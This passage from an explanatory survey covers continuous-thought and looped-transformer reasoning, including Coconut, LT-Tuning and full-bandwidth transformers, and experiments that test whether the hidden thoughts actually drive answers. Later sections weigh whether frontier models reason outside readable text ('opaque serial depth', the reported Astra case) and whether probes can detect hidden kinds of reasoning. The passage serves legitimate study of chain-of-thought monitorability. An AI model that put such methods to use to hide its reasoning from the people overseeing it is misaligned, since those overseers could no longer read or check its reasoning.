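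The researchers conclude that the loops help the model decide on its answer, unlike written reasoning that only justifies an answer the model has already chosen. For comparison, a probe could almost perfectly predict the eventual answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning.

The figures could also reflect a shift in the model's general leaning towards yes or no, with little reasoning about particular pairs. There are only two possible answers, so two sets of random guesses would agree about 500 times in 1,000. Agreement could fall to 361 if the model tended to say yes after loop 2 and no after loop 4, whatever the questions were.

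A change in the answer also doesn't show that the model reached it through meaningful steps. The researchers define a faithful process as one where altering an intermediate state changes the answer to match, but they only observed the states. The experiments that moved stored states at filler dots from one question to another came closer to testing this.

Huginn's hidden states have been harder to interpret than to plot. Geiping and colleagues followed the states of individual tokens from loop to loop and plotted them along the few directions in which they varied most. Many states settled at a fixed point. Others circled, such as the state for the "3" in a maths problem about a 3 egg omelette. The state for the word "wrong", in a question about doing something harmful, drifted steadily in one direction, and the researchers suggest that the model could use such a drift to count its loops.

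These patterns come from a few chosen examples, and they show the shape of a path but not what each point on it represents. The circling resembles patterns that other researchers have found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, where numbers are arranged around a circle like the hours on a clock face. A network that adds this way does not need to go through anything like a written intermediate step.

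## Feeding hidden states back in place of words

A looped transformer returns hidden states to earlier layers but still writes a token at every position. A model with continuous thoughts goes several positions without writing one. At each of these positions, the last layer's hidden state becomes the next input, replacing the list of numbers that would normally represent a written token. In the Rubik's cube example, the state that holds "Hungary" would return to the first layer without becoming a word, and layer 20 could then look up the capital.

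Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed this method at Meta and described it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They called it Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". They argue that written reasoning wastes computation because a model spends about the same amount on every token, although most tokens only keep the text fluent and a few need careful planning.

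### From question to answer

Coconut answers a question in four steps.

1. The program puts the question in the row, followed by a marker that opens the wordless stretch.
2. The network runs a normal forward pass. The program then takes the top-layer hidden state at the marker and, without choosing a token, adds it to the row as the next input.
3. The network runs again, and its top-layer state at the new position becomes the next input. This repeats for a set number of thoughts.
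4. The program adds a closing marker, and the model goes back to writing tokens.

With three thoughts, the row after the question is

e(start), h₁, h₂, h₃, e(end)

where e gives the usual list of numbers for a token. The state h₁ is what the network produced at the start marker, h₂ is what it produced at the position of h₁, and so on. The network needs no new parts, because a hidden state is a list of the same length as the one for a token. Later positions can attend to a thought just as they attend to a word.

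Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decided when to stop thinking. It worked about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they mostly used a fixed number.

The network needs h₁ to compute h₂, so six thoughts in a 12-layer network allow a chain of up to 84 layer-steps before the answer, instead of 12.

### Replacing the written steps one at a time

The researchers first train the model on ordinary written solutions. They then remove the written steps in stages, starting from the beginning, and put thoughts in their place. For 37 × 24, with one thought per step, the stages would look like this:

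| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 × 20 = 740, then 37 × 4 = 148, then 740 + 148 = 888 |
| 1 | one thought, then 37 × 4 = 148, then 740 + 148 = 888 |
| 2 | two thoughts, then 740 + 148 = 888 |
| 3 | three thoughts |

Training scores only the remaining text, so the thought doesn't have to resemble the sentence it replaced. At stage 1, the model still has to write "740 + 148" without having written 740 first, so it does better if the thought helps it work out that number.

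Since a thought is a list of numbers, training can trace an error in the answer back through every thought and adjust the parameters that produced them. It can't do this through a written token, because choosing a token is a discrete step. Training with thoughts is slower, though, because a model with n thoughts needs n + 1 forward passes, one after another, for each training example, whereas ordinary training handles all the positions of a text in one pass.

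The stages were essential. When the researchers trained a model only on the last stage, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below a model that answered immediately. Pfau's small networks also had difficulty learning from the answer alone.

### Where Coconut beats written reasoning and where it loses

The experiments used GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and three sets of problems: GSM8K, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In ProntoQA, the model must prove or disprove a conclusion from stated rules. In ProsQA, which the researchers created, the model is given linked rules about invented concepts, such as "every yumpus is a rempus", and must work out what a named character is. Many of the rules do not lead to the answer.

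The model used two thoughts for each of three steps on GSM8K, and one thought for each of six steps on the logic problems. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets for the main methods.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
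| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens for thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing for thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

Coconut scores about nine points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, using a third as many tokens. On ProsQA it scores almost 20 points higher.

Most of the ProsQA gain seems to come from the staged training. Two other models trained in the same stages scored almost as high as Coconut, one with identical pause tokens in place of the removed reasoning steps and the other with nothing in their place. Neither can pass a result from its top layer back to its bottom layer. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be what limits the model on the two logic tasks.

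The GSM8K results are better evidence that the thoughts themselves help. Coconut scored 10 points higher than the pause version, and accuracy rose steadily as the number of thoughts per step went from zero to one to two. We would expect this if school maths problems needed more dependent steps than GPT-2 can fit into a single pass. But the scores don't show that each thought carries out a step.

The researchers also trained models that wrote out only the later steps of a solution. These models lost accuracy quickly as the written part got shorter. Coconut lost less accuracy for the same saving in tokens, so the researchers argue for it on maths because it is efficient, not because it is more accurate.

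### Several candidate paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues think that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once. Written reasoning has to name one concept at a time. In one ProsQA problem, the model that wrote out its reasoning followed a path to a dead end and then invented a rule to get past it.

The same problem shows what Coconut does differently. The problem's rules link a character called Alex directly to four concepts: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. The researchers cut the wordless stretch short and made the model continue in words to see which concept it would name next.

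After one thought, the model spread its probability over the four concepts, with lempus highest at 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave rorpus, which branches from grimpus, a probability of 0.87. If the model had been forced to write a word after the first thought, its most likely choice, lempus, would have put it on a different branch.

Across the test problems, the model judged concepts near the end of a path more accurately than those far from it. The researchers conclude that postponing the choice of branch helps, because bad branches are easier to recognise later. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the branches one step at a time instead of following one to its end first.

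But every language model, including one that reasons in writing, spreads probability over several next words before it picks one. A spread after the first thought therefore shows only that the model hasn't settled on an answer. The comparison with search holds only if the next thought continues from several candidates, not just the leading one.

### A search that fits in one vector

A later theoretical paper showed that a small transformer can do this. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G, and the task is to decide whether F or G can be reached from A. A written chain has to start with either B or C. If it starts with B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

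We can give each of the eight nodes its own slot in a list of numbers. Each thought marks all the nodes reached so far and is scaled to be a vector of length one.

| Thought | Nodes in the thought | Number in each of their slots |
|---|---|---|
| start | A | 1 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

After three thoughts, F's slot holds 0.41 and G's holds 0, so the answer is F. The search never has to backtrack because it never drops a branch.

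Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, a different group from the one that trained Ouro, give a general form. If V_c is the set of nodes that can be reached in at most c steps, and u_v is the list of numbers for node v, then thought c is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over all nodes v in V_c)

They call this a superposition, a word from quantum mechanics for a combination of several states. The two layers of their network produce each new thought as follows:

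1. The prompt lists every link as a start node, an end node and a marker. In the first layer, attention copies both nodes into separate parts of the marker's hidden state.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the markers of links whose start node it contains. For thought 1 in the example, the match is 0.58 for A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, and zero for E→F and H→G.
3. Attention adds the end nodes of the matching links to the thought, here D and E along with B and C.
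4. Attention always gives a little weight to the wrong links too, so the feed-forward network removes any slot whose value is very small and makes the others equal.

To answer, the network compares the two candidates' slots in the last thought.

### The theorem and its assumptions

According to the theorem, a two-layer transformer with one fixed set of parameters solves this problem for every directed graph up to a chosen size. The number of thoughts it needs is about the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on the shortest route between any two connected nodes.

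The best method known that uses written steps needs about n² tokens for a graph with n nodes. A graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would therefore take about 10 continuous thoughts, compared with roughly 10,000 written tokens.

The result depends on several assumptions.

- Exactly one of the two candidates can be reached, so the network only has to compare two slots.
- The lists of numbers for different tokens don't overlap at all. This requires hidden states at least as long as the vocabulary, and those of real models are far shorter.
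- The designer fixes a maximum length for the prompt and thoughts together before choosing the parameters.
- As with the circuit theorems, training may not find the right parameters.

The comparison is also between a proven method and the best known method for written reasoning. Nobody has proved that written steps can't do better, and the researchers list such a proof as future work.

The continuous thoughts in this construction must be computed one after another, and their number grows with the length of the path, but each thought extends every branch of the search at once. This parallel capacity comes from the dimension of the vector, whereas filler tokens provide it through more positions. In theory, a looped transformer that joins paths end to end would need fewer serial steps.

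To see what training produces, the researchers trained a two-layer Coconut network from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps. It got nearly all of them right. A network of the same size got about 75% right with or without written reasoning, and a 12-layer network with written reasoning got 83%. Guessing would give 50%. The comparison did not include a version with pause tokens, which had nearly matched Coconut in the GPT-2 experiments.

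The network's internals looked much like the construction. When it produced the first thought, the second layer gave an average attention score of 2.12 to links that started from a reached node and 0.04 to the others. It also attended more to the newest nodes than to those reached earlier.

By the fourth thought, the average for links from reached nodes had fallen to 0.29, while links on the correct path got 2.23. So the trained network seems to explore widely at first and then concentrate on one path, whereas the theorem's version keeps every node at equal strength.

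One possible cause is that the training solutions show only the correct path. The researchers therefore trained another version whose target at each stage was a random node at the right distance from the start. This version also solved nearly every problem and developed a similar search. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) examines how training produces these combined states on the same graph problem.

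### Hidden states that imitate a written chain

Later methods mostly change what the model feeds back or how training constrains the content of its continuous thoughts. Coconut's training doesn't specify that content. CODI, by contrast, trains one version of the model to reason in continuous thoughts and give the right answer, and at certain steps also trains that version's hidden states to match those of a version that writes out its reasoning, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

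This deals with the weak feedback that made Coconut's stages necessary, because the model gets a signal at intermediate points as well as on the answer. But its thoughts then follow the layout of a human solution, and part of Coconut's appeal was that a model might find better steps than people write.

### Hidden states mixed with predicted words

Coconut feeds a top-layer hidden state back into the bottom layer of the language model, which learned to process token embeddings. The hidden state can look quite different from an embedding because the network computes it to predict the next word.

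In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) use this mismatch to explain why the largest of the three Llama models they trained with Coconut did worse than the middle-sized one. Their own method, LT-Tuning, mixes the hidden state with an average of the embeddings of the model's candidate next words.

Suppose the model gives 0.7 to "Hungary" and 0.3 to "Austria" as the next word. The method computes

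p = 0.7 × e(Hungary) + 0.3 × e(Austria)

and then feeds back

α × h + (1 − α) × p

where h is a hidden state from a chosen layer and α is a number between 0 and 1. The average p is made of the kind of input the bottom layer is used to, and h adds context that the word predictions leave out. The model doesn't have to commit to either country.

LT-Tuning also changes when the model uses continuous thoughts. In the training text, the researchers insert thoughts only where the model gave the correct next token a low probability. Elsewhere the model writes as usual, so its reasoning mixes words and thoughts.

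The researchers trained every model on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K and three other sets of maths problems. The table gives the average of the four scores.

| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut | LT-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 29.9% | 25.2% | 36.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.5% | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 61.7% | 41.5% | 70.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter model achieved its LT-Tuning score with a small added network that helps translate between the two kinds of list. Without that network, its average was 68.8%. Llama's smaller versions use the same table of numbers for reading tokens and for scoring them, which keeps inputs and outputs similar, but the 8-billion version uses separate tables. Removing the mixing step lowered the 8-billion model's score by 23.5 points and the 3-billion model's by only 8, as expected if the mismatch explanation is right.

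LT-Tuning beat written reasoning at all three sizes, but it added thoughts to the written steps instead of removing the steps. The table therefore doesn't show that thoughts can replace words. Some of the gain could come from extra positions at difficult places, which pause tokens also provide. The scores are also low by current standards. The best model got 58.5% on GSM8K, well below the much smaller looped model Ouro.

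### A new vocabulary of invented symbols

*Thinking Without Words*, the IBM paper that introduced abstract chain of thought, keeps discrete tokens but uses ones with no ordinary meaning. The method adds new tokens to the model's vocabulary, with labels such as A, B and AA. To solve a problem about a car's journey, for example, the model writes a short string of these tokens and then the answer. The program restricts the model to the new tokens while it writes the string.

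The symbols mean nothing to the model at first, so training has to give them a use. It alternates between two exercises.

1. The model sees the question, a written solution, a string of new symbols and the answer. The researchers block attention from the answer to the written solution. The symbols can still attend to the solution, so its information can reach the answer only through them.
2. The written solution disappears. The model produces a string of symbols from the question alone and then trains on that string together with the correct answer.

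After several rounds, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to answers another language model judges to be good. The paper reports up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance on competition maths, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. The model also came to use a few symbols very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words.

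A symbol passes far less information to the first layer than a hidden state does. However, the model can also attend to the hidden states at the symbols' positions when it produces the answer, and the first exercise trains those states to store the solution. The symbols are random in the first round, so at that point they work like filler tokens whose hidden states have been trained to store information. The main results don't separate the benefit of choosing the symbols from the benefit of having extra positions.

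### A hidden channel beside the text

A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary words and feeds back its hidden state as well. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a team that includes Microsoft researchers, combine the two at every step:

input = (W h) × s(G e)

Here h is the top-layer state from the previous position and e is the list of numbers for the token the model just wrote. W and G are learned matrices, and s squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1. The multiplication is entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each entry in the transformed state is kept. If the transformed state is (2, −1, 4) and the token's factors are (0.5, 1, 0), the input is (1, −1, 0). This adds less than 1% to the computation of a forward pass.

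Training one token at a time would be far too slow, so the researchers approximate it with repeated passes over a whole text. After an ordinary first pass, they shift each top-layer state one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the network again on all positions in parallel. Each further pass lets information travel one more position through the fed-back states.

Most of the training used a single pass. A model trained with one or two passes became unstable when the feedback ran for longer. Giving 3% of the training batches a third pass kept the predictions steady over 30 rounds of feedback.

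The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and compared them with standard transformers of the same size. The table shows scores after both kinds of model had learned to follow instructions. The first two tasks test maths and the other two test programming.

| Task | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
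|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The gains over the standard model trained on the same data are one to three points. The extra passes made training use about as much computation as an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens, so the method saves data more clearly than it saves computation. The full-bandwidth model did slightly worse on all four tasks with the hidden channel switched off, so the channel itself contributes.

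The researchers point out that the hidden channel doesn't increase the order of growth of the longest chain, which written tokens already lengthen. It changes how much information can pass from the top of the stack to the bottom, and how much of that information appears in the text. Before instruction tuning, the model often wrote shorter solutions with the channel on, as if it were doing some of the work outside the text. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, perhaps because the training examples came from models that put everything into words.

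One further experiment suggests that the channel doesn't yet hold long calculations that are missing from the text. The researchers took four answers, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to rebuild the model's stored keys and values from the text alone. After three passes, the rebuilt values were within about 1.2% of the originals, and the model predicted the same next token 99.88% of the time. Three passes carry information only two steps along the channel, so they should have missed much of any long calculation hidden there. This is an inference from four answers by one small model, and the researchers' own aim was to restart interrupted conversations.

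### Scale and use by late 2026

*The Latent Space*, a survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a field that has spread quickly from reasoning into vision, memory and communication between models. The experiments on reasoning remain small. For example, Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, used Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Their model takes a set number of continuous steps, each a predicted move from one token's vector towards the next token's, and then continues in ordinary text. It often reached correct answers in fewer steps than a model trained only on written solutions.

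In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) have the model sample its thoughts from a learned distribution, so that it can keep several good routes to an answer. The model also chooses how many thoughts to use. The paper reports better accuracy than both written reasoning and earlier wordless methods.

So far, these methods have usually made reasoning shorter. Some have also been more accurate than written reasoning, but only in comparisons with small models, often ones that learned from a few thousand written solutions. None of these experiments shows a continuous-thought model competing with the strongest systems, which write thousands of words of reasoning on difficult problems.

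No frontier developer has said publicly that it uses continuous thoughts in a released model. The nearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) cited a report by The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it repeats layers as Ouro and Huginn do, and added that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. The researcher Sebastian Raschka objected that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning. He said that, at most, the model might need fewer written steps, as might a larger ordinary model. He also thought the report might have misunderstood the technique.

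The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model that fed its hidden state back through a thousand tokens would have an unread chain of computation about a thousand times as deep as a single pass. So if Pachocki's figure counts such chains, these models don't use continuous thoughts for long stretches.

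He didn't say exactly how OpenAI measures depth. An informal test in *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* found that Astra did far better than OpenAI's earlier models with written reasoning suppressed. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) treat Coconut, abstract chain of thought and full-bandwidth transformers as departures from how current models reason, because all three let a model pass on something other than tokens whose meaning comes from human text.

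## Whether continuous thoughts carry out step-by-step reasoning

Continuous thoughts allow a longer serial chain, but a trained model may not use that depth. It could work out the answer from the question alone, or it could use the thoughts as Pfau's networks used dots, with each one doing a separate piece of work.

Suppose a model answers 37 × 24 with three thoughts, and the logit lens decodes them as 740, 148 and 888. These match the steps of the written solution, but the model can compute 148 directly from the question. Only 888 would require earlier thoughts, and the model may have found it some other way. To check, a researcher could replace the first thought with one that holds 640. If the model adds the first two thoughts, the third should change to 788, and so should the answer.

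As with the filler dots, a thought may hold a readable number that nothing later uses. Thoughts may also form a chain without holding anything the lens can turn into a word. Even if the answer depends on the thoughts, that doesn't prove they form a chain, since thoughts that work in parallel also affect the answer.

### Swapping, replacing and removing thoughts

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, argue that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five thoughts on logic problems from ProntoQA. They then gave the models questions from MMLU and randomly swapped the thoughts between questions. For comparison, they did the same with written reasoning.

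| Model | Written reasoning, original | Written reasoning, swapped | Thoughts, original | Thoughts, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply when a model was given the written reasoning from another question, but hardly changed when it was given the continuous thoughts from another question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the base model does the reasoning and that the thoughts have at most a weak influence on it.

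They also shifted hidden states along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In the two Llama models, shifting the states at the written reasoning changed the response as intended in 50% and 58% of cases, compared with 5% and 0% for the continuous thoughts. In the Qwen model, the two rates were close (12% and 10%).

The swap test had a good chance of finding nothing, because MMLU mostly tests stored knowledge and the models had learned to use thoughts on logic problems. A written argument taken from another question may also state a wrong answer outright, which makes it more misleading than five vectors could be.

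Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, reaches a similar conclusion about a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that plays chess. The model learned from written explanations in five sections, and four continuous thoughts then replaced the first two sections. Kshirsagar measured how often the model chose a legal move in 100 positions, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning.

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
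|---|---|---|
| the model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| one fixed vector, the average of thoughts from 30 other boards | 48% | 58% |
| random vectors of the same length | 48% | 60% |
| nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| zeros | 1% | 9% |

The fixed vector contains no information about the current board, yet it worked as well as the real thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that training with thoughts improved the model's parameters, but that the thoughts themselves do little when the model plays. Performance collapsed with zeros because the model never received such an input in training, so the collapse doesn't show that it needs the information in the thoughts.

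This model also had little need for its continuous thoughts, because it still wrote the other three sections in words before choosing a move. It picked a chess engine's preferred move only about 10% of the time, with or without reinforcement learning, so it may have done little reasoning at all.

The result is different for arithmetic problems. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2 on ProsQA and GSM8K, then removed all the thoughts at test time. One version used pause tokens instead of thoughts, as in Hao's comparison. Another was a Coconut model whose training kept mixing in examples from other stages.

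| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, thoughts removed | GSM8K | GSM8K, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On ProsQA, three of the four models did just as well without their thoughts. On GSM8K, Coconut lost 28 points without them. Some of that loss must come from the unfamiliar format, since Hao's GPT-2 that answered immediately scored about nine points higher than Coconut did without its thoughts. The mixed-stage model improved, perhaps because it had trained on many examples with written steps and went back to writing them.

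Aswal and colleagues also copied hidden states from one question to another, as in the transplants at filler dots, and measured how far the output shifted towards the first question's output. On GSM8K, replacing all the thoughts shifted the outputs of Coconut and CODI further than replacing the states at the question. On ProsQA, replacing the thoughts had almost no effect. Zhang's swap was the same kind of test, but it gave the opposite result on arithmetic.

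A model that can answer without its thoughts may still be sensitive to changes in them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each thought to which the answer was most sensitive and multiplied the part of the thought along those directions by up to 100. On ProsQA, this changed many more answers in Coconut and the pause model than scaling random directions did. Aswal and colleagues argue that thoughts influence answers to varying degrees, and that asking whether they are "used or ignored" is the wrong question.

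### Steering thoughts towards an answer

The main reply to the placeholder view is *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which studied models of up to 8 billion parameters. It describes continuous thoughts as compressed records of reasoning steps, with the early ones mattering most.

Some of their evidence is weaker than that description suggests. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. Small edits to an early thought had more effect. Rotating it towards the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and nudging it in the direction that most increased the probability of the right answer changed 24.1%. But making that nudge requires knowing the right answer, so the edit adds information about it. As with the amplified directions, the result shows that thoughts can change the answer, but not that they normally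 determine it.

Chang and colleagues also transplanted whole sequences of thoughts between problems. This changed the answer in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. They emphasise a different measure, the share of transplants that shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, which was 48.3% for thoughts and 30% for written reasoning. If this measure counts even tiny shifts, random disturbances would score about 50%, so 48.3% is poor evidence that the thoughts carried a plan from one problem to the other.

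Their best evidence comes from adjusting the thoughts while the model was running, using regularities they had found in the hidden states. They report that this raised accuracy on several kinds of problem without further training. Adjusting pure placeholders shouldn't have this effect. But thoughts that work independently could produce the same gain, so it isn't evidence that one thought builds on another.

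### Why these results differ

The two sides' results differ less than their conclusions. When Zhang and colleagues swapped thoughts, overall accuracy barely changed, but between 8% and 23% of individual answers did. Chang's 10.7% falls in that range. Zhang's team concluded that the thoughts hardly matter because swaps in written reasoning changed 53% to 75% of answers. Chang's team concluded that the early thoughts are important because removing only the later ones had a smaller effect.

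The effect of removing a continuous thought also depends on the task. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one of six thoughts to zeros in Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. On GSM8K maths problems, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several of the models. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Models needed only a few thoughts for most of the everyday questions they could answer, whereas on maths several models kept improving up to the sixth thought.

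Larger models changed fewer answers in these experiments. A larger model can usually do more in one pass, so it needs the thoughts less. This could explain part of the gap between the results on GPT-2 and those on Zhang's and Kshirsagar's much larger models.

Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models of the same size, so the training method matters too. Zhang's models went through the data only once per stage, compared with five times in Hao's logic experiments. Chang and colleagues found that continuous thoughts worked much better in models that use the same embedding matrix to read tokens and to score them. This is consistent with the mismatch that LT-Tuning tries to repair.

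The choice of replacement can affect any of these figures. Zeros ruined the chess model's performance, but random vectors made no difference. If a test uses only zeros, a drop in performance could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of content.

### Reading thoughts as words

Chang and colleagues trained a linear map to turn continuous thoughts into the hidden states that a model has when it writes out the same steps. The map worked well, and when they applied the model's output layer directly to the thoughts, the top token matched the written step in 38% of cases. They also trained a function whose value was meant to fall steadily from the question through the thoughts to the answer, and it did so in 99% of sequences. They interpret this as a directed descent towards a solution, but a function could pass the test by recognising each thought's position in the sequence.

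Results like these need a comparison with models that have no feedback. Coconut's probabilities spread out and later narrow, which Hao and colleagues had compared to a search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the pause-token model, which has no feedback, and the reverse in the mixed-stage Coconut model, which has feedback. The training stages therefore seem to explain the pattern better than the feedback does.

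The arithmetic results were similar. The lens found intermediate values from the written solutions more often in the pause model than in CODI. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps. So legible numbers in a row of thoughts are not evidence of serial computation, since they can appear even where the architecture rules it out.

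Continuous thoughts can also contain readable information other than numbers. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a GPT-2 model with continuous thoughts to reason in two different ways about social situations. Simple classifiers could identify the kind of reasoning from the hidden states, even when the model's final answers looked alike. The signal was strongest in the first thoughts and faded towards the last. The prompt determined the kind of reasoning, so the signal in the early thoughts may partly be a trace of the prompt. The experiment shows that a thought can be informative even when nobody can translate it into words, but it doesn't test whether later thoughts depend on earlier ones.

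### Training data with a misleading cue

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether Coconut training encourages a model to learn shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions altered so that option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested it on questions where the four options were equally likely. About 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on balanced data.

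Another version used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. In training, each question came after a passage that contained a lot of material about the right answer but didn't state it. The trained model scored close to 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without such passages scored a little over 60% in all three cases.

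These models clearly relied on the cue, but any model is likely to learn a cue that predicts the answer so well. The experiment had no model that trained on the same data with written reasoning throughout, so the nearest comparison is within a single training run. After the first pass through the data, before continuous thoughts replaced any written steps, the cue accounted for about 20% of errors on the misleading questions. After the second pass, it accounted for nearly all of them. But the second pass also trained the model on the misleading data again, so the continuous thoughts may not have caused the increase.

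If continuous thoughts did encourage shortcuts, it would mean the model can avoid serial reasoning when the data allow it, but a model trained on data without shortcuts might still need to reason serially.

### One line of reasoning or several

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the idea that a vector can carry several lines of reasoning at once. They used three 32-billion-parameter models that normally reason in words, and did no further training. At each reasoning step, they fed back the kind of weighted average of likely next words that LT-Tuning uses.

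Averaged over eight benchmarks, the three models scored 72.1%, 80.1% and 79.2% with these mixtures, and 78.5%, 82.4% and 83.0% with ordinary sampled words.

To see why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps from one of the models, QwQ-32B, on competition maths problems. They compared the model's predictions after a mixture with those after only the most likely word and after only the second most likely word. The predictions after the mixture were almost the same as those after the most likely word, and usually very different from those after the second most likely word.

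Often one word has nearly all the probability, so the mixture is almost the same as that word. The researchers therefore picked points where the top two words led in different directions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. With the logit lens, they saw both continuations developing in the first two or three layers, after which the more likely one took over and the other faded. For example, a model given a mixture of 0.6 "Hungary" and 0.4 "Austria" would continue much as if it had written "Hungary".

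QwQ had never trained on mixtures, whereas the two-layer network in *Reasoning by Superposition* had trained on continuous thoughts from the start, and each of its thoughts extended several paths through a graph. A model probably has to learn to keep track of several candidates at once. Wu's models hadn't learned this and kept following their own first choice. Adding controlled randomness to their weights raised their scores, so they could get some benefit from mixtures once they stopped doing this.

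A single line of reasoning can still be serial, because each mixture depends on the previous prediction, as each word does in a written chain. Wu's result therefore counts against extra width in the thoughts but not against depth.

### Following a result from one thought to the next

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* comes closer to testing whether the thoughts form a chain. After setting one thought to zeros, the researchers stopped the model at each later thought and measured how much its probabilities for the right answer had changed. They made the same measurements on written reasoning, using the hidden state at the end of each step.

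In written reasoning, changing a step mostly affected the next one, as expected if each step builds on the one before. In the continuous-thought models, changing a thought often had its strongest effect several thoughts later. In Coconut, changing an early thought often affected the last one most.

We would expect this result if the last thought combined 740 and 148, so it is consistent with thoughts that do separate work before a final step. It doesn't rule out a chain in which each thought builds on the one before it, because the researchers measured only the probabilities for the answer, and a change passed from one thought to the next might not affect those until the end.

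Aswal and colleagues found that on ProsQA, the best prediction of a thought in Coconut and CODI was a copy of the previous thought. Passes that mostly reproduce their input add little to a calculation. On GSM8K, the thoughts in both models changed substantially from one to the next. Serial reasoning requires such change, but the thoughts would also differ if each handled a different part of the problem.

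Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided the ambiguity by choosing a task whose written solution is a strict sequence of steps. The solution starts with the first number in a list. Each step multiplies the running value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. For the list 3, 4, 5, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the second gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. Liang and Pan trained a CODI model with three layers and six thoughts on lists of different lengths.

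With two steps, the lens found the intermediate value (13 in the example) at all six thoughts. To test whether the answer depended on it, the researchers changed the second number in the list and then restored the original hidden states at one position at a time. Restoring the state at the marker before the first thought brought back the original answer every time. Restoring the first thought did so in about 80% of cases and the second in about 70%, but restoring later thoughts had no effect. The lens could therefore read the value in the last thoughts even though the answer didn't need it there.

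The model computed the 13 at the marker, before it fed anything back. The last number in the list reached the answer position without passing through the thoughts. So with two steps, the thoughts mainly kept a result available, and the task didn't need the extra depth they offer.

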